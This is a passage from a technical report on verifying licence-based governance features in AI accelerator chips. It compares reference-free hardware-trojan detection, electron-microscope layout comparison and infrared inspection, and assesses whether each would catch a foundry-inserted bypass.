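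Comparing two current recordings from the same chip completely removes the effect of process variation, because the same transistors produce both. It also works when every chip contains the same trojan. The tester can set the threshold by measuring the noise while the chip is idle, so no golden chip is needed. In a simulated processor of about 20,000 gates, an 8-bit counter caused a visible difference in current between the two recordings that process variation would have hidden in a comparison between chips.

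The method works only if the trojan has an internal state that changes. If the trigger of the OR-gate bypass only compares a register with a secret value, it has no memory of its own and behaves identically in both recordings. A trojan that waits for a sequence of inputs is also hard to detect if it returns to its starting state after every wrong input, because it will nearly always be in that state.

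A legitimate off-switch could raise a false alarm. Its usage allowance falls with each operation, so the counter holds different numbers in the two recordings and draws slightly different currents. Similarly, the formal method for finding trojans in design code would flag a wanted off-switch. A tester could avoid most of the difference in current by sending a licence that restores exactly the number of operations used, so that each recording starts with the same allowance.

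### LASCA: a timing model as the reference

LASCA (learning assisted side channel delay analysis) takes its reference from the design files. Vakil and colleagues assume that the designer is honest, the foundry is not, and every manufactured chip contains the trojan, so comparing chips with one another would not reveal it.

Like the delay fingerprints in the previous section, LASCA looks for signals slowed by a trojan's payload. The trojan's trigger also slows signals, because its connections make the wires it reads slower to charge and discharge. Before manufacture, design software calculates how long each signal should take to travel between two registers. The tester can measure the actual delay on a finished chip by raising the clock frequency until the signal arrives too late.

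Even a genuine chip will not match the calculated delays. The supply voltage dips as circuits switch, transistors vary, and foundries keep improving their processes after releasing the models that designers use. LASCA handles each problem separately:

1. The design software estimates voltage dips for each path instead of adding the same safety margin everywhere.
2. The tester sorts the chips into fast, normal and slow groups, and averages each path's delay over many chips in a group, which reduces random variation.
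3. For each group, a small neural network learns how the measured delays differ from the calculated ones. Its inputs are 48 properties of a path, such as the number and size of its gates and the length of wire in each metal layer.
4. The tester adds the network's correction to the calculated delay and flags any path that is slower than this by more than four standard deviations of the network's error.

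The network learns from paths across the whole chip. It can learn, for example, that long wires in a certain layer are slower than expected, but the delay from an extra gate on one path should remain unexplained.

Vakil and colleagues tested LASCA in simulation on three circuits of 6,000, 40,000 and 114,000 gates, using a 32-nanometre process. They chose 720 paths, gave half of them a trigger connection and the other half a payload gate, and simulated 100 chips with random variation. With the chips sorted by speed, LASCA detected between 80.3% and 88.6% of the payloads, depending on the circuit and the speed group. It detected fewer of the triggers, which add less delay.

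The false positive rate is unclear. Vakil and colleagues' table lists values from 0.11 to 0.39 for the sorted chips and labels them as percentages, but it gives some detection rates as fractions. If the false positive figures are also fractions, the true rates are 11% to 39%. A security block of 12,500 gates might have 25,000 connections to test. A false positive rate of 20% would produce 5,000 false alarms, while a rate of 0.2% would produce about 50, which an inspector could follow up with a microscope.

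LASCA is better suited than self-comparison to detecting a bypass that a foundry has added to every block. An extra OR gate would add delay to every block of every chip, but that delay would not appear in the untampered design's timing model. In the simulated 32-nanometre process, a basic two-input gate had a delay of 45 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), more than the detection thresholds of 27 to 39 picoseconds.

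Vakil and colleagues found that including 20 or 40 trojan paths in the training data made little difference, because thousands of other paths were clean. But if the training data included the same altered path from all 2,000 blocks, the network might learn that paths of this kind are normally slow and treat the bypass as genuine. Training it mainly on circuits outside the blocks would reduce this risk.

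Modern accelerators would also be harder to test. Their gates are much faster than those in the simulations, and Vakil and colleagues assumed test equipment that could adjust the clock only in steps of 15 picoseconds. Averaging over many chips might reveal delays smaller than that. Some paths are too short to measure this way, and LASCA leaves them to power analysis. A careful foundry could also offset the added delay by replacing a neighbouring gate with a faster version, which the experiments did not test.

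Other methods also use a model in place of a golden chip. Vakil and colleagues describe earlier work that predicts a genuine chip's power consumption from a trusted simulation and small test structures on the chip. A related paper, *Golden-Chip Free Side Channel Delay Analysis Test*, extends LASCA's approach to recycled chips. All these methods would miss a bypass already in the design.

### Electromagnetic spectra without a reference

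Some recent methods use neither a design model nor a reference chip. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, January 2026) tests whether an always-active trojan leaves an unusually steady pattern in a chip's electromagnetic emission.

They made 500 recordings of an AES encryption circuit without a trojan and 500 with one. The trojan spread the bits of the secret key over many clock cycles and leaked them through small changes in power use, using eight storage elements. The analysis had three steps:

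1. Cut each recording into short windows and calculate how strong each frequency is in each window. Repeat this with several window lengths.
2. Find the frequencies whose strength stays most consistent across repeated runs.
3. Describe the results with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats a scatter of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and count the clusters.

More clusters always fit the points better, so the method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose the number:

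BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the model, n is the number of points, and L is the probability of the data under the model. The best model has the lowest score, so an extra cluster must improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its extra values.

In the clean circuit, the number of clusters was high for short windows and fell as the windows lengthened. With the trojan, the number was lower and steadier, at about three for window lengths from 200 to 400. Tahghigh and Salmani suggest that the trojan's constant activity hides the natural differences between stages of the encryption. They report no detection or false positive rates, which would mean little for a test of one circuit and one trojan.

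In March, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) followed up with *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, which tested a ring oscillator (a loop of 101 gates that switches continuously) and a trojan based on the same published example. This time the key-leaking trojan produced more clusters than the clean circuit. Its count stayed near ten, the maximum the researchers allowed, at every window length. The ring oscillator's count was high for short windows and fell for longer ones.

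The key-leaking trojan made the count steadier in both experiments, but it lowered the count in January and raised it in March. A tester who relied on the January results and looked for an unusually low count would have missed the trojan in March. The tester could look for steadiness instead, but would need to know how much the count varies in a genuine circuit. In both experiments the researchers learned this from a clean version of the same circuit, so they relied on a golden reference to interpret the results.

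The method could also raise false alarms when applied to an off-switch. Petrie's main security block uses a ring oscillator to generate random numbers, so an accelerator with 2,000 such blocks could contain 2,000 legitimate ring oscillators. A detector built to find this type of trojan might flag all of them. An inspector could instead treat the oscillation as evidence that the random number generators are present, ideally with a probe close enough to show where each signal comes from.

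### Letting the majority define normal

Another approach is to treat the most common behaviour as genuine. In February 2026, Tahghigh and Salmani used a mixture model to look for trojans that activate only sometimes. They turned each electromagnetic recording into an image of frequency over time, extracted its main features with an image-recognition network, and reduced them to a single number. The model then sorted the recordings into clusters and labelled the largest one normal. If there was only one cluster, it classified the circuit as trojan-free.

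The tests covered four trojans in an AES circuit, one at a time, with about 1,000 encryptions for each. Two leaked the key. The other two switched off encryption and sent the original message straight to the output. Of the trojans in the electromagnetic experiments, these two most closely match a governance bypass, because they let data past a function that should control it.

| Circuit | Recordings in the unusual cluster | Verdict |
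|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 0% | Clean |
| Key leak, triggered once | 50% | Suspect |
| Key leak, triggered twice | 40% | Suspect |
| Encryption bypass, one trigger value | 21% | Suspect |
| Encryption bypass, several trigger values | 35% | Suspect |

All five verdicts were correct, but the trojans were active unusually often. The method flags a circuit as suspect only if the unusual cluster holds at least 20% of the recordings. Tahghigh and Salmani say that a triggered trojan may appear in only 2–5% of recordings, in which case the method would pass the circuit.

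The 21% result is also less convincing than it looks. The reported trigger times imply that the bypass was active in about 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, or 11%, so the model put roughly twice as many recordings in the unusual cluster as belonged there. If it had sorted them correctly, the share would have been below 20% and the circuit would have passed.

A bypass that never activates during the test also produces only one cluster, so a chip whose bypass requires a secret 64-bit value would count as clean. But a working off-switch could produce two clusters if the tester withdrew the licence for part of the test, and the method would then flag the chip as suspect.

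*A Golden-Free Unsupervised ML-Assisted Security Approach for Detection of IC Hardware Trojans* (Ghimire, Alkurdi and colleagues, 2024) tested clustering on 32 manufactured chips. Each chip had eight ring oscillators, which served as sensors because they slow down slightly when nearby circuits draw power. The researchers measured every chip in 25 conditions, 23 with a trojan and two without, which gave 800 cases. With data from 24 chips, their best method detected 92.8% of the trojan cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 93%.

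The accuracy figure is misleading because 92% of the cases contained a trojan, so a test that labeled every case infected would have been 92% accurate. The low false positive rate is better evidence that the sensors could distinguish infected cases from clean ones, though few cases were clean.

The algorithms produced four clusters, but Ghimire and colleagues needed the known answers to identify the clean, trojan-free one. Only 8% of the cases were clean, so a rule that treated the largest cluster as normal would probably have chosen an infected cluster and flagged the clean cases as anomalies.

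A verifier could check each cluster by opening one or two of its chips and comparing them with the layout file. Ghimire and colleagues note that earlier clustering proposals recommended this kind of partial reverse engineering. It would destroy far fewer chips than building a large golden sample. If all the chips carried the same bypass, they would form one cluster, and the verifier would find the bypass only by examining the opened chips.

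### What replaces the golden chip

Only the comparison over time comes close to needing no reference, and it works for a narrow class of trojans. The other methods replace the golden chip with another reference. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works, assuming that a foundry has added the same dormant OR-gate bypass to every security block on every chip.

| Method | What the examiner trusts instead | Would it find the bypass? |
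|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: different regions | Golden chips or simulations that supply the expected slopes | Unlikely, because one gate is too small a change |
| *SeMIA*: identical structures | The other copies on the chip | No, because all the copies match |
| Hoque and colleagues: different times | The same circuit, earlier or later | No, if the trigger has no changing state |
| LASCA: signal delays | The design files and timing model | Possibly, because the gate delays the licence signal |
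| Tahghigh and Salmani: steadiness of spectra | An expectation of how much a clean circuit varies | Unlikely, because a dormant gate emits almost nothing |
| Tahghigh and Salmani: mixture model | The most common behaviour | No, while the bypass is dormant |
| Ghimire and colleagues: clustering | On-chip sensors, and known answers or opened chips | No, unless someone examines an opened chip |

For an agreement between rival states, a trusted design model is probably the most useful replacement for a reference chip. Both sides can examine a design before manufacture and keep identical copies, whereas neither can see inside a finished chip without special equipment. Agreement among most chips or blocks is much weaker evidence when one party made all of them.

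However, the design model still depends partly on the foundry, because the timing calculations use the foundry's data on how fast its transistors switch. LASCA's neural network would correct many errors in these data because it is trained on measurements of chips, but those chips also come from the suspected foundry. A verifier would want to check the foundry's data against simple test circuits whose structure inspectors have confirmed under a microscope.

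The verifier would also need the detailed design files for at least the security blocks and the paths they control, and would have to review the design for a bypass before using it as a reference. With the same files, the verifier could compare the chip's physical layout directly with the design, without predicting how fast a genuine gate should be.

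## Electron-microscope comparison with the design: four chips from 90 to 28 nanometres

The most direct way to check a chip against its layout file is to photograph the circuitry. This usually requires a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It shows details far too small for a light microscope, but the examiner has to cut the chip open first, which destroys it. A later section covers infrared imaging, which leaves the chip intact.

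*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well electron-microscope images reveal differences between a chip and its layout file. The study used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. These sizes are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more densely packed circuits.

### A red team that changed the files

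Moos had designed the chips during a PhD and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and the original layout files. They could not add gates to finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. If a file lists a NOR gate where the chip has a NAND gate, an examiner sees the same mismatch as if a foundry had swapped the gates.

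The red team made ten changes to each file, at random positions:

- **Four added cells.** The file showed a filler cell where the chip had a working logic cell. Filler cells occupy the gaps between working cells and compute nothing, so the chip appeared to contain extra logic.
- **Six replaced cells.** The file showed a different working cell of the same size.

The four chips had 3,410,580 cells in total, and 40 of them (about 0.001%) no longer matched their design files. The blue team had to find those cells without knowing in advance where they were.

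The random choice of cells made the test easier than a real inspection might be. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a knowledgeable attacker would choose changes that are hard to see.

### Preparing and photographing the chips

A chip's transistors lie beneath a stack of metal layers that contain the wires. The blue team worked from the back, so it could reach the transistors without removing the metal layers one at a time. It cut into the chip with a computer-controlled milling machine and used choline hydroxide, which etches silicon, to expose the back of the circuitry. The microscope then took several thousand overlapping pictures, or tiles.

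In these pictures, vias appear as bright spots. A via is a small vertical connection between layers, and the vias in a logic cell join its transistors to the wiring above. The number and position of the spots help identify the type of cell.

The blue team then had to work out which part of which picture showed which cell. Software stitched the tiles into one large image, and the layout file supplied the outline and label of every cell. Pictures taken from the back are mirror images, so the coordinates had to be flipped and sometimes rotated. Small stitching errors had also stretched the image into a slight trapezoid, which simple scaling could not correct. The researchers used a perspective transformation, which converts a position (x, y) in the file into a position (x′, y′) in the image:

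x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The four corners of the chip give eight equations, enough to calculate the eight unknowns from a to h. According to the instructions for the study's software, emsec's *ChipSuite*, users still have to measure the remaining misalignment by hand on about every fifth tile and manually adjust the brightness thresholds until vias show up clearly.

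### Two ways to recognise a changed cell

To find added cells, the software looked for vias, which show up as bright spots in the images, wherever the design file showed a filler cell. Filler cells contain almost no vias, so several bright spots there suggested hidden logic.

The study used template matching to find replaced cells. For each cell type, it used an image of one cell as the template and compared every other cell with the same label against it. When two cell types looked too similar for this to work, it compared only the positions of their vias.

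The template came from the chip itself, so if a foundry replaced every cell of one type in the same way, the template would include the change and all the cells would match it. A verifier could avoid this by taking the expected via positions from the detailed cell library. Dorschel and colleagues say their later method would work with such data.

### What the blue team found

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
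|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False positives, added-cell check | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives, replaced-cell check | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
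| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 on the three larger processes. Thirty is a small sample, since a method that misses 10% of changes would have about a 4% chance of finding all 30. All three misses were at 28 nanometres, where the method found only half of the replaced cells.

The university's press release reports about 500 false positives among more than 1.5 million standard cells. The researchers' own results list 517 false positives but more than twice as many cells, possibly because the release left out the fillers. On the researchers' figures, the software wrongly flagged about one cell in 6,600, or 0.015%. The release mentions the false positives straight after describing the success on the three larger processes, although 360 of the 517 came from the 28 nanometre chip.

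The false positive rate was highest at the largest and smallest circuit sizes, about one in 3,300 at 90 nanometres and one in 4,100 at 28. It was about one in 95,000 at 65 nanometres and one in 61,000 at 40. Image quality accounts for part of this difference. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false positives, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells. An inspector can't clear a covered cell by looking at the image again, and may need to open another chip.

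For every real change, the software flagged about 14 unaltered cells, so people still had to review the results, which is manageable for 554 flagged cells. For all four chips, the microscope work took 146 hours and the computing 14 hours, not counting preparation. The software runs on a laptop, though the full dataset takes up 300 gigabytes. Laboratory equipment is the larger expense. *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost of the field's preparation and imaging equipment at several million dollars.

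### Better results from the same pictures

The researchers published their pictures, software and simplified layout files, which is unusual in this field. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues found only 30 published sets of tools or data and could reproduce the main results of just seven. Because the Bochum data were public, Dorschel and colleagues could test a new detection method on the same pictures in 2026.

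Their method reduces each cell to a set of via positions. To establish the normal pattern for a cell type, it overlays about 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, so dust on one cell has little effect. It then calculates how far an observed set of vias V is from a reference pattern R:

d(V, R) = 1 − (vias in both) / (vias in either)

If a cell has ten vias and all ten match the pattern for its label, the distance is 0. Suppose another cell type also has ten vias and shares eight of these positions. The two patterns have 12 different positions between them, so the distance to the second type is 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33. The software compares the two distances:

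Δ = d(V, other type) − d(V, labelled type)

Here Δ is +0.33, so the label fits. If a foundry had replaced the first type with the second, Δ would be −0.33 and the software would flag the cell.

| Process | Replaced cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False positives, 2023 | False positives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
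| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method found the three changes that the 2023 software had missed, so the old pictures contained enough information to detect them. It did badly on the 65 nanometre chip because it misidentified bright flaws in the pictures as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons. Locating the vias on the 28 nanometre chip still took a laptop up to 20 hours, and manual review took two to four hours per chip.

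The 2026 result is weaker evidence than a new blind test would be, because pictures of the altered cells had already appeared in the original study. The 2026 result also covers only six replaced cells per chip.

### The gap between 28 nanometres and an AI accelerator

Little published work covers the processes used for AI accelerators, which Petrie puts below 7 nanometres. Most of the chip-imaging studies that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed examined chips made on processes between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four covered processes of 22 nanometres or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Another 39 papers did not name the process. Government or commercial laboratories may be able to do more than they publish, but a verifier could not assume that they can.

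Better microscopes would help. The Bochum researchers recommend instruments designed for imaging chips, and a clean room to keep out dust. But Dorschel and colleagues found that the cells themselves look more alike at 28 nanometres than at 40, even after averaging has removed most of the noise, and they expect the trend to continue.

Chip designers could make inspection easier by avoiding the cell types that are hardest to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues did this in a 28 nanometre processor design, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An agreement could require designers to avoid those cell types in a governance feature.

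### Photographing only the security blocks

The layout file shows where every security block should be, so a verifier does not have to photograph the whole chip. In the illustrative accelerator, if the transistors are evenly spread, each block is a square about 20 micrometres wide. All 2,000 blocks together cover 0.8 square millimetres of the 800-square-millimetre chip, slightly less than the area the blue team photographed on the 28 nanometre chip.

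The time needed depends on how much detail the pictures must show. For an area A, a pixel width p and a time t spent on each pixel,

T = (A / p²) × t

The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) includes settings of 3.2 and 32 microseconds per pixel. With pixels 5 nanometres wide, photographing one square millimetre would take about 36 hours at the faster setting and 15 days at the slower one. Halving the pixel width would quadruple both times.

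The example accelerator would have about 20 times as many cells per square millimetre as the 28 nanometre chip, counting four transistors per cell and treating its memory as ordinary logic. Showing each cell in the same detail would require pixels about 4.5 times narrower, and the microscope time per cell would stay at the blue team's 0.09 seconds. The table uses this figure and the false positive rates from the 28 nanometre chip. The 2026 column combines the new method's 91 false positives with the 17 from the original check for added cells.

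| Part photographed | Cells | Time on one microscope | False positives, 2023 rate | False positives, 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One security block | 12,500 | 18 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| Ten blocks | 125,000 | 3 hours | 31 | 9 |
| All 2,000 blocks | 25 million | 26 days | 6,100 | 1,800 |
| Whole chip | 25 billion | 70 years | 6.1 million | 1.8 million |

These estimates cover one layer of one chip and leave out preparation. They also optimistically assume the pictures would be as clear as those of the 28 nanometre chip. A hundred microscopes could photograph the whole layer in about eight months, but at ten seconds per flagged cell, reviewing 6.1 million false positives would take around 17,000 hours of work. Reviewing only those in all the security blocks would take 17 hours.

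Photographing only the blocks saves microscope time but still destroys the chip. The verifier would also have to reach blocks scattered across the die. In accelerators, several dies can share a package under one metal lid, which the examiner has to mill off without damaging the dies.

### Using the repeated blocks to sort the alarms

Because the blocks are copies, a verifier could ignore many false positives. A change to the block's design appears in the same place in every copy, while dust falls at random. If the verifier photographed ten blocks with the same layout, 31 false positives would be normal at the 2023 rate, but the chance of three or more falling on at least one cell position would be about one in 45,000. Several alarms at one position would therefore deserve close examination.

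This calculation assumes that false positives are independent. Those caused by dust are, but software that tends to misread a particular cell type could raise a false alarm at the same position in every block. For the same reason, photographing more copies may not reveal a change that the software missed in the first. A foundry could also alter only some of the blocks, so a single alarm at an important cell, such as one that controls the enable signal, would still need checking.

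### Presence and changes inside a block

If every cell in the pictures matches the layout file, the verifier has strong evidence that the block's logic cells are present. The comparison would expose a chip that passed its licence tests with one shared checker instead of 2,000 separate blocks, because the declared positions would contain the wrong cells.

Imaging is also much better than power measurement at finding a small bypass. An extra OR gate is one of 12,500 cells in an image of a block, and the size of the rest of the chip does not affect how visible it is. If the gate were placed where filler should be, it would resemble the 16 cells added in the 2023 study, all of which the blue team found. It would be harder to detect if it replaced another working cell.

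Comparing only the cell layer can miss some changes inside the block. Someone could reroute a wire in the metal layers above without changing any cell, and a licence-checking key built into the circuit might also be encoded in those layers. Some published alterations leave the visible layout unchanged, so even a perfect match on every layer would not rule out all tampering.

### Following the wires

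The verifier has to examine the wiring to confirm that the feature is connected. If someone disconnected the licence signal, as in the first section's example, the licence circuit's cells could remain as designed, and pictures of them would not reveal the disconnection.

Photographing the wiring requires a different and slower process. Karadağ and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. Remove the package, and often cut through one sample chip to measure the thickness and material of each layer.
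2. Remove one layer at a time with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions, keeping the surface flat and stopping before the next layer is damaged.
3. Photograph each layer and stitch its pictures together.
4. Align the layers so that each via meets the correct wires above and below.
5. Identify the wires, vias and cells, and reconstruct the netlist from them.

Mistakes in one step carry over to the next. Uneven polishing can leave material over a wire or remove the wire, so perfect results require several samples of the same chip. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months.

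Gehrmann and colleagues have made wire identification much more accurate. They adapted an image-recognition model from Meta using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, made on processes as small as 20 nanometres. They counted only errors that would change the circuit, such as a false break in a wire or a false connection between two wires. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on new pictures of those chips and 5.53% on the other seven. The best earlier method they could reproduce had rates of 4.44% and 22.25%. Training on all 14 chips reduced the model's error rate on chips it was trained on to 0.62%.

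Even these rates are high for tracing a long connection. If a signal passes through 20 wire segments, and the error rate is taken as the chance of misreading each one, the software would read the whole path correctly 88% of the time at an error rate of 0.62%, but only 32% at 5.53%. A verifier with the layout file has an easier task than someone reconstructing an unknown circuit, because the file shows where each wire should go. A misread wire would usually appear as a mismatch that a person could check.

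Tracing the connections inside a block is feasible and could show that the allowance counter controls the adder or data switch next to it. Petrie proposes placing the essential logic right beside the security logic, so many of the important wires would be short. If photographing each metal layer took as long as photographing the cell layer, a dozen layers over ten blocks would need about 37 hours of microscope time.

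A bypass elsewhere is much harder to rule out, because it could be anywhere on the chip. The layout audit that Petrie recommends can find one only in the layout file. To rule one out in the finished chip, the verifier must also confirm that the other 99.9% of the chip, including its wiring, matches the file. The estimate of 70 years on one microscope covers only the cell layer.

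## Infrared inspection combined with self-test

Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so a verifier can examine only a sample and must judge the remaining chips from that. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a much cheaper method that leaves the chip intact on its circuit board. It combines infrared images, which show the chip's larger structures, with a self-test that checks the fine detail. Huang, a hardware designer, wanted users to be able to confirm that their own chips are correctly built, which is close to what a verifier of a governance feature needs.

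### Photographing a chip through its back

Silicon absorbs light when a photon (a particle of light) has enough energy to free an electron, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy E in electronvolts depends on its wavelength λ in nanometres:

E ≈ 1,240 / λ

Orange light at 600 nanometres has about 2.07 electronvolts per photon, so silicon absorbs it. Above roughly 1,107 nanometres, photons have too little energy for silicon to absorb them, and the light passes through. Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they stop working at about the same wavelength. At around 1,050 nanometres, enough light gets through the chip and the sensor still detects some of it.

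The picture is dim because, at 1,000 nanometres, a sensor might have a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and silicon 0.3 millimetres thick passes about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about 100 times weaker than in visible light. Huang compensated with a brighter light and exposures of several seconds.

The procedure is simple:

1. Remove the filter that blocks infrared light from an ordinary digital camera, and attach a microscope lens.
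2. Shine infrared light-emitting diodes (1,070 nanometres in Huang's set-up) at the exposed back of the mounted chip.
3. Photograph the light that passes through the silicon and reflects off the lowest metal layer, next to the transistors.

Huang photographed a touchscreen controller from older iPhones at 1.67 micrometres per pixel and a 55 nanometre chip at 1.86, with a close-up at 1.13. The pictures showed memory arrays, data converters and input-output circuits. Some unusually large transistors were visible in the close-up, but ordinary logic appeared only as a texture. A gate made on a 28 nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, which is less than one pixel even at the close-up's resolution.

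### Making an imitation too large to hide

A self-test can check gates that are too small to photograph, but extra circuitry could recognise the test and supply the correct answers. Huang's solution is to design the test so that this extra circuitry would have to be large enough to show up in the pictures:

1. The self-test checks the fine structure of the circuit.
2. A cheat who has altered the circuit must add logic that imitates the correct answers.
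3. The test mixes values stored during normal operation and during testing into a checksum, a short number that depends on all of them.
4. The altered circuit stores some wrong values, so the imitation has to keep a correct copy of them as well.
5. The designer includes more stored bits until even the smallest imitation would be visible.

If the imitation needs an area a for each bit, and the pictures reveal any addition larger than B, the number of bits n must satisfy

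n > B / a

Suppose a security block is licensed for 1,000 operations and performs 300. A genuine block's counter would then read 700, but a cheat has altered this one so that it stays at 1,000. A gate or two could fake the answer if the test only checks whether the block has a licence. To pass a test that mixes the counter's value into the checksum, the cheat needs a second, accurate counter with the ten bits required to count to 1,000.

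Huang estimates that each extra bit would need a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) and a handful of gates. On a 28 nanometre chip, a few bits in the checksum would be enough, because the imitation would change several square micrometres and alter how the area reflects infrared light. This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that the extra gates sit close together. Huang suggests that delay measurements could force a cheat to cluster them, since signals take longer to travel between scattered gates.

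### A dormant bypass needs no imitation

The checksum does not help against the OR-gate bypass from the first section, E = R AND (L OR T). While the trigger T is 0, every register holds its correct value, so the modified chip produces the correct checksum without having to fake it.

The circuit that detects the trigger might still be visible. *ZTEE*, an assessment of ways to verify chips by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, estimates that comparing 64 bits with a secret value takes more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors. A shorter secret would need fewer gates but would be easier to guess. A tester who knew where to enter the value could try every 40-bit secret in about 18 minutes at a billion attempts a second.

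This gives the attacker a reason to use a larger trigger, but it does not set a firm minimum size. A trigger that waits for the same byte several times in a row needs only an 8-bit comparison and a small counter. An attacker might also reuse storage or comparison circuits already on the chip. Flashbots lists proving a minimum trojan size as an open problem.

### From hand-held pictures to automated scans

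Huang took the 2023 pictures by hand and chose the sharpest from dozens. By 2024 Huang had built a robotic microscope, which takes seconds per square millimetre according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on Huang's blog, Bunnie Studios. Huang then proposed combining the pictures with scan chains, the factory test wiring that links a chip's registers. On newer processes, the tester would split the chain into segments and send each one an unpredictable pattern, which would force an imitation to use more logic.

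On a 130 nanometre chip, individual gates appeared as separate dots, and Huang thought a full count was reasonably likely to work. At 22 nanometres, Huang estimated that the images could rule out hidden logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops. On the most advanced processes, the images could reliably reveal an imitation only if it needed hundreds of gates to pass the self-test. Bunnie Studios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) lists automatic gate counting and rigorous limits on hidden logic as future work, so these figures are informed estimates rather than measured detection rates.

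Some changes add no gates. *IRIS*, a 2024 conference talk Huang gave under the nickname bunnie, described a circuit that encrypts data by repeating the same calculation 14 times. If someone ties certain control wires together, only two of the repetitions affect the result. The chip still encrypts and decrypts consistently, with about the same timing and power use. The change might involve only vias, and infrared pictures would look identical to those of an unmodified chip.

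An attacker could weaken a security block in a similar way by fixing most bits of its nonce, the random number that each licence must match. Nonces would then soon repeat, and old licences would work again. A tester could detect this without an infrared image by collecting nonces and checking for repeats. If only 32 of the 128 bits varied, there would be a 50% chance of a repeat after about 77,000 nonces.

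In 2026 Huang applied the method to a production chip. Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x* describes a 22 nanometre security chip made compatible with infrared inspection. Its designers could have hidden several kilobytes of memory behind a secret sequence of inputs without noticeably affecting chip size or power use. According to Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, infrared images would readily reveal an extra memory block or extra columns in an existing one. The images do not show individual rows, so Huang could not rule out someone with special access to the foundry hiding a few dozen bytes. A second public key for fake licences could fit in 32 bytes, although using it would also require extra logic.

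### Lids, coolers and smaller gates

Large accelerators are usually mounted with the back of the silicon facing up, which suits infrared inspection. Huang's talk recommends a thin, polished back with no paint or film. Bunnie Studios' *Designing The Light Source for IRIS* (2024) includes an infrared image by the photographer Fritzchens Fritz of a fairly recent graphics chip, the 5 nanometre Nvidia chip in the GeForce RTX 4090.

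A data-centre accelerator has a cooler and sometimes a metal lid, which the inspector would have to remove and replace without damaging the chip. Memory stacked on top of the logic would block the view. Some of the newest manufacturing processes put power wires on the back of the chip, where the metal would reflect the light before it reached the transistors.

The method also depends on the type of silicon. Huang's talk says that the heavily doped silicon in Intel chips scatters too much light, and lists SMIC, China's largest foundry, as a possible second case. If SMIC's silicon does have this problem, the method might work poorly on accelerators that SMIC makes, which would be a serious limitation in an agreement between the United States and China.

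The scan itself would take roughly six hours for an 800-square-millimetre accelerator. Huang's machine photographs an area about 0.8 by 0.45 millimetres in under ten seconds, and about 2,200 pictures would cover the chip without overlap. The earlier estimate for photographing one layer with an electron microscope was 70 years.

However, the pictures would contain far less detail. The table assumes the illustrative accelerator, with 100 billion evenly spread transistors, and the finest pixels from the 2023 paper. Smaller pixels would add little detail because the wavelength of the light blurs finer features.

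| Structure | Transistors | Area (µm²) | Pixels at 1.13 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare computing units, 1% of the chip | 1 billion | 8 million | 6.3 million |
| Hidden memory of 4 kilobytes | 197,000 | 1,570 | 1,230 |
| One security block | 50,000 | 400 | 310 |
| Trigger that compares 64 bits | 400 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| One added OR gate | 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

IRIS could therefore help rule out a large bank of computing units outside the feature's control. Any ungoverned units powerful enough to be useful for AI would occupy millions of pixels in the image, and an inspector could compare them with the layout file. But someone could cheat without extra units if a few gates can release the governed ones from the feature's control.

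Even the 64-bit trigger would be hard to spot, because it would cover about two and a half pixels and have a similar texture to the genuine logic nearby. A large die also has plenty of room for it. On the Baochip-1x, more of the logic region is empty space than working gates. Filling that space with self-testing circuits, the design method mentioned in the first section, would leave fewer places to hide a trigger.

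The inspector also needs to know what a genuine chip looks like. Huang's talk assumes that both altered and unaltered versions are in circulation, so an inspector can compare pictures of the two. If every chip contains the same change, the inspector would have to predict the correct picture from the layout file.

### A separate guarantee processor

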